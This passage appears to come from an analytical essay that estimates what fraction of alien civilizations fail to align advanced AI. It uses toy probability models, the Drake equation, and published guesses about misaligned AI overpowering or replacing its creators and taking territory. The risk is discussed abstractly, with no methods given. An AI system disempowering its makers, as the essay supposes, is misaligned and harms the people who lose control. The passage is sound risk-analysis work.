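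Civilizations that reach either plateau never build the AI in question, so the failure rate excludes them. Only the alignment and oversight layers remain, and with the same 50% chances, the failure rate is 0.5², or 25%. By the same arithmetic, an optimist who puts Earth's overall risk at 1%, with four equally reliable layers, should give a 10% chance that Earth fails if it builds such AI. Estimates for Earth can therefore be low even when the failure rate among builders is fairly high, if much of the optimism comes from expecting that the AI will never exist.

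The two plateaus also differ in how widely they would apply on other planets. A technical plateau would presumably hold for every civilization if the science is impossible, but might not if it is only too hard for humans. A cultural plateau depends on the species, and the ban would have to last for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. A species whose ban broke down after 500 years would be counted with the civilizations that build AI.

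Cappelen and colleagues argue that the more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable its safety mechanisms must be, and that there are limits to how reliable anyone can make them. If these limits are general, they are part of the difficulty of oversight that all civilizations share, but how close a species gets to them depends on its competence.

Their definition of destruction also needs adjusting. It includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. It excludes cases where an AI holds political power but lets people run their own lives, though such an AI would be a misaligned successor if its makers would reject its goals on reflection. The definition also covers terrorists using AI to destroy humanity, which is not an alignment failure.

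### A worked model

When there are many factors, it can be simpler to go back to comparing the shared difficulty with each civilization's competence. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate this. The shared difficulty, D, has the same value for all civilizations, and our uncertainty about that value follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Competence, C, varies between civilizations along a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A civilization fails when D is greater than C.

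Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If we knew D, the failure rate would be Φ(D), the share of civilizations whose competence is below it. Since we don't, we need the average over the possible values of D. The difference D − C has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so

expected failure rate = Φ(1 / √2) ≈ 76%

Earth's chance of failing is Φ(1 − c), where c is Earth's competence. The chance is 98% if Earth is one unit below average, 84% if it is average and 50% if it is one unit above.

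The expected failure rate is 76%, lower than the 84% chance that an average Earth fails, because the problem is probably too hard for an average civilization. Being less competent than average makes little difference when failure is already likely, but being more competent can be enough to succeed.

The failure rate remains very uncertain. Its median is Φ(1), or 84%, and its central 80% interval runs from about 39% to 99%. If competence varied twice as much between civilizations, the expected rate would fall to 67% and the interval would narrow to 44% to 87%, because the outcome would depend more on each civilization's competence and less on the difficulty they all share.

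Learning Earth's outcome would also change the estimate more if Earth succeeded than if it failed. If an average Earth failed, the expected failure rate would rise only from 76% to 84%, because the model already predicted failure. If it succeeded, the rate would fall to about 32%.

People who publish estimates for Earth usually don't say where they think humans rank. The next table keeps both standard deviations at 1 and sets the average difficulty so that Earth's chance of failing matches the estimate in the first column.

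| Chance that Earth fails if it builds such AI | Expected failure rate if Earth is one unit below average | If Earth is average | If Earth is one unit above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 12% | 32% |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 95% | 68% | 88% | 97% |

A forecaster who gives Earth a 50% chance of failing could reasonably expect a quarter or three-quarters of civilizations to fail. Differences in competence also pull the overall rate towards 50%. If an average species has a 5% chance of failing, less competent species have a higher chance, which raises the overall rate to 12%.

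The model relies on a single scale and leaves out civilizations that build AI by another method and so face partly different problems. Those differences would act much like extra variation in competence.

### One third

Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves. Suppose someone accepts that figure and, in the spirit of his pessimism about humans, also gives Earth an 80% chance of failing. In the model, with the same standard deviations as before, the two numbers are consistent only if Earth is about 1.45 units below average, which puts humans in the bottom 7% of builders.

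That is a strong claim about a species nobody has compared with any other. It is possible, and humans could rank somewhat higher if competence varied more. But anyone who finds it implausible has to raise their estimate of the failure rate or become more optimistic about Earth.

Soares says in a footnote that the example of humanity keeps his guess as high as a third. How far one example should move a guess depends on how firmly the guess was held. One way to express that firmness is to treat the guess as a record of imaginary past cases. Suppose Soares would otherwise have guessed a quarter. If that guess is as firm as if he had watched eight civilizations and seen two fail, a ninth case that fails raises it to three out of nine, or one third. If it is only as firm as a record of two cases, equivalent to half a failure in two, the same example raises it to one and a half out of three, or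 one half.

Soares calls his guess wild, so it should presumably be closer to the second kind, and humanity's example should have changed it more. However, humans haven't failed yet, so they count as less than a full failure, which favors a smaller change. Their failure would also be weaker evidence about other civilizations if Soares has separate reasons to think humans are unusually badly coordinated.

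His third also covers species that never build such AI. If a fifth of them never do, the failure rate among builders is 42%.

### A lifetime of 100 to 200 years

Garrett's figure, from his paper in *Acta Astronautica*, is a length of time. He uses it in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilizations whose signals astronomers could detect now. With most of its factors rolled into one, the equation is

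N = R × L

where R is the rate at which signalling civilizations appear in the galaxy and L is how long they keep signalling on average. If one appeared every century and lasted 200 years, there would be about two at any time, and it would be no surprise that nobody has found them.

To get a failure rate from L, we need to know how long the survivors last. Suppose civilizations that fail signal for 100 years and those that succeed signal for a million. For the average to be as low as 200 years, only about one in 10,000 can succeed. If one in ten succeeded, the average would be about 100,000 years and the galaxy would contain about a thousand signalling civilizations. But Garrett calls 100 to 200 years typical. If that means the median lifetime, only slightly more than half of civilizations need to fail.

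The same average lifetime fits a failure rate of 51% or 99.99%, depending on whether the average is a median or a mean. Garrett's remark that almost all civilizations collapse suggests the higher figure. The lack of signals is consistent with a short lifetime, but also with long-lived civilizations that are very rare or that stop using radio.

Garrett also counts AI-run wars that leave no successor as collapses, so a 99.99% rate of collapse would mean a lower rate of alignment failure. If such wars accounted for half of the collapses, the rate of alignment failure would be about 50%.

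### An average of 1.6%

A forum essay written for a prize competition gives a much lower figure, about 1.6%, for the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. It combined people's answers to questions about the separate steps towards such a catastrophe into many synthetic forecasts. About a third of these gave a risk below 1%, and 7.6% gave a risk above 35%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds, converted back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is 9.65%.

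A commenter objected that the arithmetic mean gives the right betting odds for someone who doesn't know which of several worlds they are in. The objection is even clearer for civilizations, because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of civilizations. Suppose 100 civilizations each have a 0.1% chance of failing and another 100 have a 50% chance. On average, about 50 of the 200 will fail, or 25%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 3%, which would mean only about six failures.

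The geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts, as the commenter agreed. If three experts study the same question and give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, the pooled forecast is 1 to 100. The essay's author replied that the whole distribution matters more than the average, and that either mean was defensible because the distribution came from a survey of forecasts. That is a fair answer about how to summarize opinions, but once someone has settled on a distribution for the failure rate, its expected value is the arithmetic mean.

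Replacing 1.6% with 9.65% still doesn't produce a failure rate for civilizations. The synthetic forecasts vary because people disagree about Earth, not because civilizations differ, so the fact that a third of the forecasts are below 1% doesn't suggest that a third of civilizations are nearly safe. If people disagree mostly about logical facts, the spread is similar to Ben's uncertainty about whether 5% or 95% of civilizations fail. If they disagree mostly about how sensible human governments will be, the spread has little bearing on other civilizations.

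### Counting civilizations or counting stars

The failure rate gives each civilization one vote, but some questions are about how much of the universe misaligned AIs end up controlling. If a share f of civilizations fails, and a misaligned successor takes on average r times as much territory as a civilization that succeeds, then

share of territory under misaligned AI = f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

If f is one third, the share is 5% when r is 0.1, one third when r is 1, and 83% when r is 10.

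Soares gave a pair of numbers that fit this formula. He guessed that if humans never built superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe. When somebody does arrive, then, it is a misaligned AI 37.5% of the time, slightly more than a third. Taken literally, this would mean that misaligned AIs spread over 1.2 times as much space, but the numbers are far too rough to support that conclusion, and Soares probably just rounded them.

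Greenblatt's guess that evolved life ends up with about half of all resources is also a claim about territory. It could imply the same failure rate as Soares's estimate of a third, though it looks more pessimistic. The two agree if misaligned successors take, on average, twice as much as successful civilizations.

Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. A species might tell its aligned AI to leave most stars alone, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would have a use for all of them. But some failed civilizations may leave behind a machine that never expands, because it can achieve its goal without leaving home. The amount of territory a civilization gains also depends on how early it sets out and how fast it expands.

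The choice matters if another civilization takes humanity's place, because those who spread widely are more likely to reach humanity's stars. The earlier calculation of the value lost should therefore use the territory share instead of the failure rate. With a third of civilizations failing and r at 10, the replacement would achieve on average 17% of the good that humanity would have done, rather than the 67% calculated from the failure rate.
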